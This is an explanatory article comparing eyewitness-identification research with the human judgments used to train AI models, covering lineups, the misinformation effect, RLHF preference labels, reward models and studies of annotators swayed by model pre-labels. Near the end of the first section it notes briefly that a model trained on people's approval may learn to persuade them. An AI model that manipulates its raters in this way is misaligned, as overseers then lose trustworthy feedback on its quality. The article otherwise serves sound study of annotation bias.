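# What eyewitness research teaches about human judgments used to train AI

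## How is an annotator like an eyewitness, and how not?

Companies that build AI models pay people called annotators to make judgments, which the companies use to train or test their models. An annotator might mark whether a photograph shows a pedestrian, rate an answer for accuracy, or pick the better of two chatbot answers to the same question. Psychologists have studied eyewitness reports of crimes for more than a century. They have learned a good deal about how these reports go wrong and which procedures help prevent errors, and some of what they learned has little to do with crime. For both a witness at a lineup and an annotator at a screen, other people choose the options, write the instructions, and act on the answer.

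### From the crime to the courtroom

A lineup is a set of faces that includes the suspect and several fillers, people the police know to be innocent. In the United States it usually consists of six photographs, according to the National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), a chapter in a manual for judges. British police commonly use nine faces. The witness may pick one face or none. Fillers make the test harder, since a witness who only vaguely remembers a beard has to choose among several bearded men. They also reveal some errors, since any witness who picks a filler is wrong. Officers show the photographs all at once or one at a time. If they catch somebody near the scene soon after the crime, they may show the witness that person alone. This procedure, called a showup, hints at the answer by offering only one option, and the Supreme Court has called the practice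 "widely condemned."

The guide uses one case throughout. A man seized a 16-year-old student walking to a friend's house, dragged her into roadside bushes and sexually assaulted her. She fought free, and a passing driver saw him. The two witnesses described a white man in his mid-twenties with brown hair and a goatee. The police suspected Uriah Courtney and put his photograph among five fillers. Only two of the fillers had any facial hair, and Courtney's goatee was the most conspicuous. The officer who showed the photographs knew which one was Courtney's. The student said his was "most similar", but that she was "not sure" and was 60% confident. The driver also picked him. At the trial, the student said she was sure and would never forget what he looked like, and Courtney was sentenced to life in prison. After he had served eight years, a court allowed a new DNA test of the student's clothing.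 The test excluded him, and a database linked the DNA to a man who lived near the scene.

Federal judges use the Supreme Court's test from *Manson v. Brathwaite* (1977) to decide whether a jury may hear such an identification. A judge can find that a lineup was suggestive and still admit the result if the witness seems reliable based on five factors: how well the witness saw the culprit, how much attention they paid, how accurate their earlier description was, how certain they were when they made the identification, and how much time had passed since the crime. None of these factors concerns the fillers' goatees or what the officer knew.

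DNA testing has since uncovered many cases like Courtney's. Wells, Small and colleagues (1998), in *Recommendations for Lineups and Photospreads*, reviewed the first 40 people in the United States whom DNA cleared after a conviction, and found that eyewitnesses had wrongly identified 36 of them. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice at Duke University now counts 455 such exonerations, and the share involving misidentification has fallen. The National Academies put it at about 70% of just over 375 cases, while McKinley and Peterson (2023), in *Using objective measures to examine the effect of suspect-filler similarity*, give 66% of 397. These errors can also harm other people. The Innocence Project's *DNA Exonerations in the United States* lists 165 cases in which investigators later found the real attacker, and those attackers were convicted of 154 further violent crimes.

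These percentages need some care because DNA clears people of crimes that leave biological traces, especially rape, and a case of rape by a stranger is likely to depend on the victim's identification. Among all 147 exonerations recorded for 2024, with or without DNA, Michigan State University (2025) reports mistaken identification in 26%. Exonerations also can't show how often witnesses err in general, because nobody retests ordinary cases. The rate at which witnesses pick fillers gives a partial measure. In an expert report for a lawsuit against Detroit's police, the psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera (2023) cites studies of nearly 17,000 real witnesses. When those witnesses picked somebody, they picked a filler nearly 40% of the time.

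Psychologists questioned the reliability of eyewitnesses long before DNA testing. Hugo Münsterberg, a psychologist at Harvard, argued in *On the Witness Stand* (1908) that honest witnesses are often wrong, and lawyers attacked him for it. Systematic experiments became more common in the 1970s. Elizabeth Loftus showed that information a witness receives after an event can alter their memory of it, often without their noticing. Robert Buckhout staged a purse-snatching for television, showing the thief's face for about three and a half seconds, and invited viewers to phone in their pick from six men. The 2,145 callers chose each of two innocent men about as often as they chose the thief. The American Psychology-Law Society, a division of the American Psychological Association, issued four official recommendations for lineups in 1998 and expanded them to nine in 2020.

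Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025), in *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, count 59 controlled experiments among the works that the 1998 document cites, and 145 experimental studies in its successor. They also describe recommendations that psychologists have since dropped. Psychologists once urged officers to warn witnesses that the culprit might have changed his appearance, until later research showed that the warning produced more false picks and no more correct ones. Psychologists also preferred to show photographs one at a time, until a large field study found little difference. Yet 61% of the agencies that answered a 2020 survey by the National Policing Institute still showed photographs one at a time. So anyone who copies current police practice without checking the research behind it may well copy a rule that researchers have dropped.

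### What the tester controls

In 1978 Gary Wells, who later led the work on both sets of recommendations, drew a distinction that has organised the field ever since. System variables are factors affecting accuracy that the people running the test control, such as the instructions or the choice of fillers. Estimator variables are factors they cannot control and whose effects they can only estimate afterwards, such as the lighting at the crime. Estimator variables can have large effects. In a 1987 experiment that Kovera describes, participants watched a film of a robbery and then judged a lineup correctly 45% of the time if the robber had been bareheaded and 27% of the time if he had worn a knitted cap. Police cannot change what a robber wore, and Wells argued that researchers who want fewer wrongful convictions should focus on what the police can change.

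Annotation also has both estimator variables and system variables. The designer of a labelling project can't change the fact that two answers are very close in quality, or that a question in organic chemistry is hard. But the designer can choose the annotators, give them twice as much time, or send a hard item to a chemist, whereas the police can't choose who witnesses a crime. Much of what is an estimator variable for the police is therefore a system variable for an AI company, so the company can do more to improve its results and is more responsible when they are bad.

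In 1990 Wells and Luus offered an explanation of why a change in the instructions matters so much. They compared a lineup to an experiment, an analogy that Wells and colleagues later made a foundation of the official recommendations. The hypothesis is that the suspect is guilty, the photographs are the materials, and their arrangement is the design. Like an experimenter, the officer instructs the witness, shows the photographs and records the answer. The police then revise their view of how likely the suspect is to be guilty. Anything that can spoil a psychology experiment can therefore spoil a lineup. The officer may press the witness for an answer, ask searching questions about the suspect but none about the fillers, or reveal whom the police suspect. The officer may also emphasize a pick that confirms the hypothesis and ignore a witness who picks nobody.

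Courtney's lineup was badly flawed by this standard. The officer knew the hypothesis and could have revealed it unintentionally. Anyone who had the description in mind could also infer it from the photographs. A control group would have shown this. People who never saw the crime would hear the description, look at the six photographs, and choose one. If most of them chose Courtney, a witness's choice of him would be weak evidence that the witness remembered him.

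Wells and colleagues concede that the analogy has a limit. An experimenter who suspects a chance result can test more subjects, but the police cannot add more witnesses. An annotation project, which might test whether a new version of a model writes better answers than the old one, is closer to a real experiment in this respect. Its designer can recruit more annotators as the budget allows, give half of them different instructions, and compare the results.

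### From the screen to the reward model

A preference label records which of two model answers an annotator judged better, and it is the judgment most like a lineup pick. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how developers usually collect these labels. A developer hires a data vendor, and they agree on instructions, which are typically intricate and cover many priorities and corner cases. The developer's current model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and an annotator reads both and marks a preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so doesn't allow a tie. For training, developers commonly keep only which answer the annotator preferred, so a slight preference for A and an overwhelming one both become "A". The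 vendor delivers the data in weekly batches, often over about six weeks, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of the early batches. A small contract of this kind costs around half a million dollars.

The labels then train a reward model, a second model whose only task is to give any answer a score. Nobody ever told the annotators to produce scores, so the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

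P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ turns the difference between them into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.9. The difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75, so the formula predicts that annotators will prefer A about three times out of four. Equal scores would give a probability of 0.5.

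For each label, training adjusts the reward model to make the annotator's recorded choice a little more probable. The push on the scores is proportional to the probability the model had given to the other choice. If the model gave A a probability of 0.75, the push is 0.25 when the annotator picks A and 0.75 when the annotator picks B. A label that contradicts the model therefore pushes three times as hard in this example as one that agrees with it, whether the annotator noticed a real fault in A or clicked the wrong button.

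The formula also uses only the difference between the scores, a property familiar from lineups. Answers with scores of 2.0 and 0.9 yield the same prediction as answers with scores of −5.0 and −6.1, so a simple choice between A and B cannot record that both were terrible. Lambert points out that the chosen answer is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

In the last step, the developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

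Human labels are one of several sources of such training data. When a program can check answers to a mathematics problem, it can mark a correct solution as preferred and an incorrect one as rejected without an annotator. This also works for instructions with a testable condition, such as writing a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. For other tasks, a developer may use another AI model to generate the preference, which practitioners call AI feedback. Many teams that are new to RLHF skip human data because it is expensive and awkward to collect. The leading companies' mix of human and AI preferences is not public, and as of 2026 no openly released model came with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers gathered it. The largest recent public collections are NVIDIA's HelpSteer sets, the latest from 2025. Still, according to Lambert,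 professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular models. People also write prompts and work on tasks at the edge of what models can do, and ordinary users add judgments when they choose between two chatbot answers or click thumbs up or down.

### Nine recommendations and their counterparts

All nine recommendations from 2020 concern things the police control, and each has some counterpart in the labelling pipeline. The table pairs them only by analogy, so it doesn't show whether the procedures would help annotators. It condenses the police recommendations from the official document and the society's announcement of it, which Newswise carried. In the right-hand column, a gold question is an item with a known answer that the designer mixes in to check the annotator, and a pre-label is a label that a model suggests before the annotator decides.

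| Recommendation to the police | First issued | Nearest step in annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Interview the witness as soon as possible, on video, before any lineup | 2020 | Asking annotators for their own answer before they see a model's |
| Write down the evidence against a suspect before placing him in a lineup | 2020 | Deciding which items go to annotators, and on what grounds |
| Have someone run the lineup who does not know which person is the suspect | 1998 | Hiding from annotators and their supervisors which model wrote which answer |
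| Choose fillers who do not make the suspect stand out | 1998 | Choosing the alternatives beside the answer under test, and the gold questions |
| Tell the witness that the culprit may not be in the lineup | 1998 | Telling annotators whether they may reply "tie" or "neither" |
| Take a statement of confidence at once, whether or not the witness picks the suspect | 1998, widened in 2020 | Recording how sure the annotator is, or how strong the preference |
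| Record the whole procedure on video | 2020 | Logging what annotators saw, in which order, and every change of answer |
| Do not repeat a lineup with the same witness and the same suspect | 2020 | Sending an item back to an annotator who has already judged it |
| Avoid showups where a lineup is possible | 2020 | Asking for a verdict on a single answer, or on a pre-label |

Some of these pairs are closer than others. Hiding which model wrote an answer is almost the same as hiding the suspect's identity from the officer running the lineup. Requiring written evidence against a suspect has a looser counterpart. The requirement is meant to keep people out of lineups when the police have little reason to suspect them, since even a good witness's pick means less if the suspect was probably innocent to begin with. The closest equivalent in annotation is choosing which outputs to show people, but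 showing an annotator a faultless output doesn't carry the risk of harm that putting an innocent person in a lineup does.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A witness works from memory, while an annotator usually has the item on the screen. In an experiment by Megreya and Burton (2008), which Kovera reports, having the evidence in view did not make people more accurate. Some participants saw a live man for 30 seconds and then looked for him among ten photographs. When his picture was there, 70% found him and 10% picked somebody else; when it was missing, 20.5% picked an innocent face. Other participants had the man in front of them while they looked at the photographs. When his picture was there, 66.9% found him and 15% picked somebody else; when it was missing, 37.8% picked an innocent face, nearly twice the rate from memory. Strangers' faces are notoriously hard to match, and two paragraphs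 of text may be easier to compare. But an annotator who compares two long conversations also relies partly on memory, because the first has scrolled off the screen before the second ends.

Kovera wrote her report for a lawsuit over an identification that was halfway between an eyewitness's judgment and an annotator's. In 2018 a thief took about $3,800 worth of goods from a shop in Detroit. A face-recognition program compared a badly lit still from the security video with a large database and returned Robert Williams, who was innocent. Police then showed six photographs to a security professional who had watched the video but had not been at the scene. She had the still in front of her and knew that the software had found a suspect. The lead detective, who knew which photograph was Williams's, stayed in the room. After seven minutes she picked Williams. The police treated her as an eyewitness,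 but she was doing an annotator's job, checking a pre-label with the evidence in view and a strong hint about the expected answer.

Many labels also have no correct answer to check them against. Either Courtney assaulted the student or someone else did, and DNA settled the question, though eight years late. No such test can settle which of two poems about a goldfish is better. Labels of this kind presumably make up a growing share of human labels, as developers leave more of the checking of proofs and programs to machines. For these labels, researchers cannot use the measure on which eyewitness research relies most, the proportion of picks that are correct. They can still test whether annotators change their preference when the designer swaps the order of the answers or tells them which one the company hopes will win. If annotators do, something other than quality is affecting the labels,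 and researchers can establish this without knowing which poem is better. Lambert lists several known biases of this sort, including a tendency to give too much weight to the opening of an answer.

A lineup decides one case, often on the word of one person, whereas a reward model learns from thousands of labels, so individual careless errors should do less harm in annotation. Having many labels offers less protection against errors that annotators share. Witnesses can share errors too. In the Innocence Project's records, as Kovera cites them, 32% of the misidentification cases involved more than one witness who picked the same innocent suspect. Five witnesses identified Kirk Bloodsworth, who was sentenced to death for a murder he did not commit. Agreement among witnesses is weaker evidence when they all responded to the same poor likeness or the same hint.

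Finally, annotators' judgments change the model they are judging, whereas nothing the witnesses said changed Courtney's face. In RLHF, the developer trains a chatbot toward whatever the annotators rewarded, then has the altered chatbot write the next batch of answers for them to judge. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 such rounds. If annotators in the first round slightly favour long answers, those in the second will see longer ones. A habit that would occasionally lead to a wrong pick in a police lineup can thus become a trait of the model. A model trained on people's approval may also learn to persuade them.

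## How does a suggestion change what people report?

When the security professional in Detroit looked at the six photographs, she knew that software had already found a suspect. Psychologists call this kind of hint a suggestion. A suggestion is something in a question, or in what a person hears or reads after an event, that points towards one answer. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured the effect of suggestions by giving them to some people and not to others. Computer scientists and survey researchers now run similar experiments on annotators, using a model's pre-label as the suggestion.

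### One word in a question

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of car crashes. After each film, the students described the crash in their own words and then answered questions about it. One question asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, but the verb was different for each of five groups of nine students. The average estimate was 40.8 mph for "smashed", 39.3 for "collided", 38.1 for "bumped", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted".

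Four of the films showed staged crashes, so the researchers knew the true speeds. On average, the students estimated 37.7 mph for a crash at 20 mph, and 39.7 and 36.1 mph for two crashes at 40 mph. Changing the verb shifted their estimates by as much as 9 mph, while doubling the real speed shifted them by no more than 2 mph. The students had very little idea how fast the cars were going, so the wording could easily influence their estimates.

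The verb may have only tipped undecided students towards a higher number, or it may have changed what they remembered. To find out, Loftus and Palmer showed a different crash to 150 students. They asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked another 50 the same question with "hit", and asked the rest nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, against 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of those not asked about speed. The difference persisted among students who had given similar speed estimates. Of those who had estimated 6 to 10 mph, 27% of the "smashed" group reported glass, compared with 9% of the "hit" group.

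Loftus and Palmer concluded that the students had merged the film and the question into a single memory of a worse crash. But students who had no memory of the road surface might also have reported broken glass because they reasoned that a smash usually leaves some. *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?* reports that the verb's effect on speed estimates has also "proven difficult to replicate". Its authors suspected that the effect depends partly on whether people first describe the crash in their own words, as the 1974 students did.

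Using "the" instead of "a" can make a question suggestive. Noba's *Eyewitness Testimony and Memory Biases*, a teaching text by two memory researchers, describes a 1975 experiment in which more people said yes to "Did you see the broken headlight?" than to "Did you see a broken headlight?" The word "the" implies that there was one. Instructions to annotators can do the same. "Which answer contains the factual error?" implies that there is an error, unlike "Does either answer contain a factual error?" The advice to use neutral wording with annotators is based here on an analogy with witnesses.

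### The stop sign and the yield sign

In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) gave people a false detail and then tested whether they could still recognise the true one. In the main experiment, 195 students watched 30 slides in which a red Datsun turned a corner and knocked down a pedestrian. Half saw the car at a stop sign and half at a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign. The sign in the question was correct for some students and wrong for others. After 20 minutes of unrelated reading, they looked at pairs of slides and tried to pick the one they had seen.

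Of the students whose question had named the right sign, 75% picked the right slide, compared with 41% of those whose question had named the wrong sign. The second figure is below the 50% expected from guessing. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect, and hundreds of later studies have found it with other materials. Loftus and colleagues found it again using slides of a second accident. People read a description of the slides, supposedly written by someone who had studied them for much longer. When the description contained a false detail, such as a shovel in place of a pair of skis, 55% chose correctly, compared with 71% when it did not mention the detail.

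The misleading question had more effect when people read it later. In an experiment with 648 students, some read the question straight after the slides and others just before the test, up to a week later. Among students who weren't tested immediately, 46% of those who read it early chose the right sign, compared with 31.5% of those who read it late. The late readers had already partly forgotten the sign. They were also more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

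### What happened to the memory?

Psychologists have argued for decades about why people picked the wrong sign. The question may have altered their memory, leaving no trace of the stop sign. They may have remembered both signs but believed they had seen the one they had only read about. Or they may never have noticed the sign on the slide, and accepted the question's version because they had no reason to doubt it.

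Students may also have known what they had seen and gone along with the question to please the experimenter. Loftus and colleagues tested this by telling 90 students afterwards that one question might have assumed a particular sign, then asking which sign they had seen and which the question had mentioned. Of the 17 students who had read about the wrong sign and then chosen it, only two now said that they had seen one sign and read about the other. This is good evidence against deliberate compliance, but it leaves other explanations open. For example, a student who never noticed the sign would also claim to have seen the one in the question.

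To estimate how many students had noticed the sign, the researchers showed the slides to another 90 people and immediately asked them to fill in a sketch of the scene. Overall, 45% drew or named the correct sign. The share was higher, between 52% and 60%, when the sketch already included a car at the junction to draw attention there. If 45% of the students in the main experiment had noticed the sign and all the others chose the one mentioned in the question, 45% would have picked the right slide, close to the 41% who did. People can recognise more than they can draw, so this calculation probably exaggerates the number who missed the sign. Still, it shows how much of the effect could occur without any damage to memory.

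In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza devised a test to detect whether a suggestion damages memory. In their experiments a person might see a hammer in a series of slides and then read a text that called it a screwdriver. The usual test asked people to choose between a hammer and a screwdriver. McCloskey and Zaragoza asked some people to choose between a hammer and a wrench, which nobody had mentioned. A person who had only accepted the screwdriver could no longer choose it. But if the text had erased the hammer from memory, the person would have to guess.

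In this invented example, 50 out of 100 people remember the hammer and 50 don't. People who remember no tool at all guess, and half their guesses are right. In every row below that has a suggestion, the people who don't remember the hammer accept the screwdriver.

| What the suggestion does | Correct when the choice is hammer or screwdriver | Correct when the choice is hammer or wrench |
|---|---|---|
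| There is no suggestion | 75 | 75 |
| It only fills the gap for the 50 who don't remember | 50 | 75 |
| It also makes 20 others think they saw both tools, and they choose the screwdriver | 30 | 75 |
| It also erases the hammer from 20 memories | 30 | 65 |

When the choice is between a hammer and a wrench, a suggestion lowers the score only if it erases the memory of the hammer. McCloskey and Zaragoza found that misled people did about as well on this test as people who had read nothing misleading, and concluded that the suggestion had left the original memory intact. The test cannot show how many misled people confused two sources and how many had never noticed the hammer, because neither lowers the group's score below that of people who read nothing misleading. To find out, researchers have to ask people where they came across each tool. In a later experiment, misled people were as accurate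 as the others on the test but took longer to answer, whether they chose rightly or wrongly, so the suggestion had interfered with something even if it hadn't erased the memory.

Psychologists drew a useful rule from the dispute, the discrepancy detection principle. A suggestion is more likely to change what people report if they don't immediately notice that it conflicts with what they remember. Even if they notice, they may still report the suggestion because they decide it is more reliable than their memory.

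### Suggestions to someone who has the text in view

A person can accept a suggestion without any failure of memory, so suggestions can influence annotators even though they can look at the item again. An annotator who skims a paragraph, or reads it carefully and remains undecided, is in much the same position as the student who never noticed the sign, and can adopt the model's label for lack of their own answer.

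Information attributed to a computer can persuade people even on subjects they should know more about than a computer, such as their own past. In experiments that Noba describes, researchers told people that a powerful computer system had analysed their questionnaires and found that a certain food had once made them ill. Some came to remember the illness and became less interested in the food.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports one of the most direct tests of pre-labels. The researchers recruited 410 annotators through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and collected more than 7,000 annotations. The main texts were 200 excerpts from group conversations about health and the Covid vaccines, held in New York in 2022. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for the themes, such as "Not wanting to get the virus" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five annotators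 read each excerpt and ticked whichever labels applied, and a label counted as the crowd's if at least three ticked it.

Each annotator worked in only one of four groups. One group worked without help, and the other three saw labels that OpenAI's model GPT-4 had chosen. The labels appeared under the text as "Suggested tags" for one of these three groups and as "Suggested tags from AI" for another. For the last group, the interface had already highlighted them. Schroeder and colleagues then counted how many of GPT-4's labels the crowd had also chosen.

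| Annotators out of five who had to agree | Overlap with GPT-4, no suggestions shown | Overlap with GPT-4, suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least three | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least four | 24% | 56–65% |
| All five | 8% | 28–38% |

Highlighting the labels in advance produced the highest figure for unanimity, 38%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1, the overlap was lower but still large, at 65% for a majority of three.

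The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, though some of the extra time went to answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Annotators who saw suggestions about the New York texts reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community. About 12% of answers to the researchers' check questions were wrong, and the suggestions did not significantly change that rate.

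Next the researchers used the labels as an answer key for testing models, as developers often do. They scored the models by F1, which penalises both wrongly added and missed labels and equals 1 for a perfect match. GPT-4 scored .47 against the key from unaided annotators and .79 against the key from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose in the same way, from .44 to .79.

GPT-4 gave the same answers both times. Its score rose because the answer key had changed to match them more closely. The experiment doesn't show whether the new key was more or less accurate, because the researchers had no independent record of which labels applied to each excerpt. Higher agreement among the annotators isn't independent evidence of accuracy, since they had all seen the same suggestions. The new key could still have been better, because unaided annotators agreed with one another only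 weakly to moderately on this task, and GPT-4 may have noticed themes that they overlooked.

Some of the changes would nevertheless alter what a health department learned from the conversations. Unaided annotators found people "Basing decisions on data" in only 4 of the 200 excerpts, the fewest for any personal motive for vaccination. When GPT-4's suggestions appeared under the text, annotators found it in 19, and it tied for second most common. Suggestions could change the results most where GPT-4 used a label differently from the unaided annotators. Agreement between people and GPT-4 on health education by community organisations rose from an F1 of .20 to .76, while agreement on life after the pandemic was already high and stayed at .81.

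### Errors missed and errors added

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions in tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI," and the annotator had to decide whether the statement was correct. Experts had already established the true figures, so the researchers could count mistakes. The researchers had written the "AI" suggestions by hand, which let them choose where to put the errors.

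Each annotator checked ten tables. For the first three, the suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, depending on the group. The researchers scored only the other seven, four with wrong suggestions and three with correct ones. Annotators could err by accepting a wrong figure or rejecting a correct one. Average accuracy was between 66% and 68%. Someone who rejected every suggestion without looking at a table would have scored 57%, only about ten percentage points lower.

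Annotators caught some kinds of error more often than others. They caught 82% of invented or mistyped figures, such as one with two digits swapped, and about 77% of real figures taken from the wrong row or year. But they caught only 31% of figures that broke one of the task's definitions, even though those definitions were printed at the bottom of every screen. In one table, the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to people who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% accepted it. The same people who let some errors through also changed figures that had been right, so they weren't simply deferring to the machine.

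The experiment also tested several ways of changing how people check. Half of the annotators had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. As the researchers had predicted, they rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, and so missed more errors. But they also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared in the fuller statistical analysis. The paper's summary presents the extra work as harmful, which is fair if the concern is missed errors, but the extra work did not lower overall accuracy. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of annotators made no meaningful difference.

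Attitudes to AI made more difference. A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views of AI accepted more of the wrong figures. Sceptics were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers couldn't assign these attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their accuracy. Because every annotator saw suggestions, the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better without them.

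### When do suggestions help?

Suggestions can help a great deal. Beck, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media*, asked 21 students to sort tweets about the German government's Covid measures into four groups: unrelated, neutral, supportive or critical. Seven students worked without suggestions. Another seven saw suggestions from a language model trained on 200 expert-labelled tweets. The remaining seven saw suggestions from a model that also learned from their answers as they worked. The researchers later dropped one of these students, who had accepted almost every suggestion in under a second.

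The new tweets were mixed with 60 that the experts had labelled. Students who worked alone agreed with the experts on 71% of these, compared with 91% for the group with the fixed model and 83% for the group with the adapting model. Unlike the rise in GPT-4's score, this was a gain in agreement with an independent standard.

However, the 60 test tweets came from the 200 that the researchers had used to train the model, so its suggestions matched the experts' labels 97% of the time for the group with the fixed model and 94% for the other group. On expert-labelled tweets outside its training data, the model was right only 68% of the time. The students therefore received much more accurate suggestions on the test than a model would normally give on new material.

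A rough calculation shows why this matters. Let *p* be the annotator's accuracy when working alone, *q* the accuracy of the suggestions, and *a* the share of items on which the annotator simply takes the suggestion:

accuracy with suggestions = *a* × *q* + (1 − *a*) × *p*

Suppose a student takes the suggestion three times out of four and judges the rest of the items alone. If the student's accuracy alone (*p*) is .71 and the suggestion's accuracy (*q*) is .97, the formula gives .91, which happens to be what the students achieved. If *q* is .68, it gives .69, slightly worse than working alone. On these assumptions, suggestions help only if they are more accurate than the person who receives them.

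Real annotators can do better than the formula predicts, because they don't accept suggestions at random. The students rejected many suggestions that were plainly silly. For example, the model tended to label any tweet containing the word "measures" as a comment on government policy, including one about a Hamburg bar fitting a working lock to its door. A person sees that mistake at once. Other mistakes are harder to see. In the emissions experiment, annotators caught most swapped digits but missed most breaches of the definitions. Annotators add most to a model when they make different mistakes from it and its mistakes are easy to see.

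Models have improved a lot since these experiments, so on tasks with right answers, their suggestions should make the average label more accurate. The remaining errors may be harder to find, because a model that no longer makes mistakes over the word "measures" will mostly fail on items that are difficult for people too. For a subjective task, *q* in the formula has no clear value. Whether a speaker's remark about the vaccine shows "Resilience, Connection, & Hope" depends partly on the reader. If a developer wants to know how people read the remark, even a sensible suggestion spoils the measurement.

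Expertise probably protects annotators from suggestion to some extent. In *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains*, Schulz, Meyer and colleagues (2019) had five experts in medicine and four in teaching read students' written diagnoses of fictional patients or pupils and mark where the writer proposed an explanation, gathered evidence, weighed it or drew a conclusion. Five of the nine received suggestions from a model that was mediocre at the task, with an F1 of about .6. They accepted roughly 55% of the suggestions, and many of those they rejected were wrong only about where a passage began or ended.

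These suggestions saved time. Medical experts who had them worked 35% faster than they had before, while those without them worked 21% faster, presumably through practice. In teaching, experts were 20% faster with suggestions and 11% faster without. The suggestions also raised the experts' agreement with the model, which was about 0.1 higher than that of experts who worked alone, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In medicine, some of this difference remained after the suggestions stopped. Schulz and colleagues considered the bias negligible because experts with and without suggestions agreed with each other about as well as two experts without them did. But the study had only two unaided experts in each field, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

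Practice, rather than medical knowledge, may have protected these experts. Each had already annotated 250 such texts without suggestions and had settled habits before the model was introduced. Schroeder's annotators saw their 20 labels for the first time along with GPT-4's suggestions. A developer could test this explanation by giving half of a group of newcomers a few days of unaided practice before showing them any pre-labels. This goes further than having annotators record their own judgment on each item before they see the model's label.

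### Does a warning protect people?

How well a warning protects witnesses from a suggestion depends on when it comes and how much detail it gives. In a 1982 experiment by Edith Greene, Marlene Flynn and Elizabeth Loftus, people warned just before reading a misleading text read it more slowly and resisted it better. Warnings after the text did little. This fits the discrepancy detection principle, since people who expect false details have a reason to compare the text with their memory as they read. But when Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay pooled the experiments in 2014, they found that warnings after the misinformation cut its effect to less than half on average. If a witness never noticed a sign, a warning can't supply the memory, but it can stop the witness from treating a misleading question as evidence about the sign.

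The experiments on annotators offer less direct evidence. Schroeder and colleagues labelled some suggestions as coming from AI, which only hints that they may be wrong. Annotators rated these suggestions about as helpful as the unlabelled ones, and a majority of the crowd still adopted more than 80% of them. Schulz and colleagues came closer to a warning by telling their experts to accept a suggestion only if they would have marked the same passage without it. The experts still moved somewhat towards the model. Since every expert with suggestions received this instruction, the experiment can't show how far they would have moved without the instruction.

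In the emissions experiment, half of the annotators began with three wrong suggestions. They were no better at catching errors in the next seven tables than annotators who began with three correct ones. But nobody told them that the first three suggestions were wrong, and those who missed the errors had no reason to become suspicious. A fairer test of whether experience helps would reveal the correct answers after the first three tables and then measure whether people checked more carefully.

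A general warning might simply make annotators more suspicious, in which case they would catch more errors but also reject more correct labels, as the sceptics did. Warning them about a particular mistake and showing them how to recognise it would help more. Annotators already caught four out of five invented figures, so a reminder to check the digits would add little. They needed help with the definitions, where they missed more than two-thirds of the errors. A worked example of a figure that appears in the right row but still breaks the rules might help. This proposal is based on the pattern of their mistakes, and the experiment did not test it.

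## What information should be withheld until a judgment is recorded?

People who are warned about a suggestion still see it and have to resist it. The alternative is to withhold the suggestion until they have recorded their answer. Police forces can do this by having an officer who doesn't know which person is the suspect run the lineup, and crime laboratories can do it by controlling the order in which an examiner sees the contents of the case file. The evidence for both procedures comes from witnesses and forensic examiners, so the case for using them with annotators rests mostly on analogy.

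### An officer who doesn't know the answer

In a double-blind lineup, neither the witness nor the officer showing the photographs knows which one shows the suspect. Psychologists call a lineup single-blind if the officer knows, as in Courtney's case.

An officer who knows which photograph shows the suspect can give it away without meaning to, through remarks that sound like ordinary care. Kovera and Andrew Evelo, in a 2017 review that Palo Alto University's *Foresight in Blind Line-up Procedures* summarises, imagine a witness who can't decide between the second and third photographs. The officer asks what seems familiar about the second, which is the suspect's. If the witness had lingered on a filler, the same officer might have suggested looking at all the photographs again.

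Canter, Hammond and Youngs (2013), in *Cognitive Bias in Line-Up Identifications*, measured how administrators influence people who have no memory to rely on. They showed 240 people who had witnessed nothing the twelve photographs that police had shown to a key witness in the Lockerbie airliner bombing, and asked them to pick the man whom a court had convicted. Twelve administrators tested 20 people each, and half of them knew where the man's photograph was. People picked him 10.83% of the time when the administrator didn't know, close to the 8.33% expected from guessing, and more than twice as often when the administrator knew. With only twelve administrators, one or two who hinted heavily could have produced much of the difference. People with no memory of a culprit are also probably easier to steer than real witnesses.

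Charman and Quiroz (2016), in *Blind Sequential Lineup Administration Reduces Both False Identifications and Confidence*, assigned 312 students to act as lineup administrators or as witnesses to a mock crime, and secretly filmed the lineups. When administrators knew which photograph showed the suspect, witnesses picked innocent suspects more often but guilty suspects no more often, and they were more confident in the false picks. The films showed that these administrators smiled more often while the witness was looking at the suspect's photograph.

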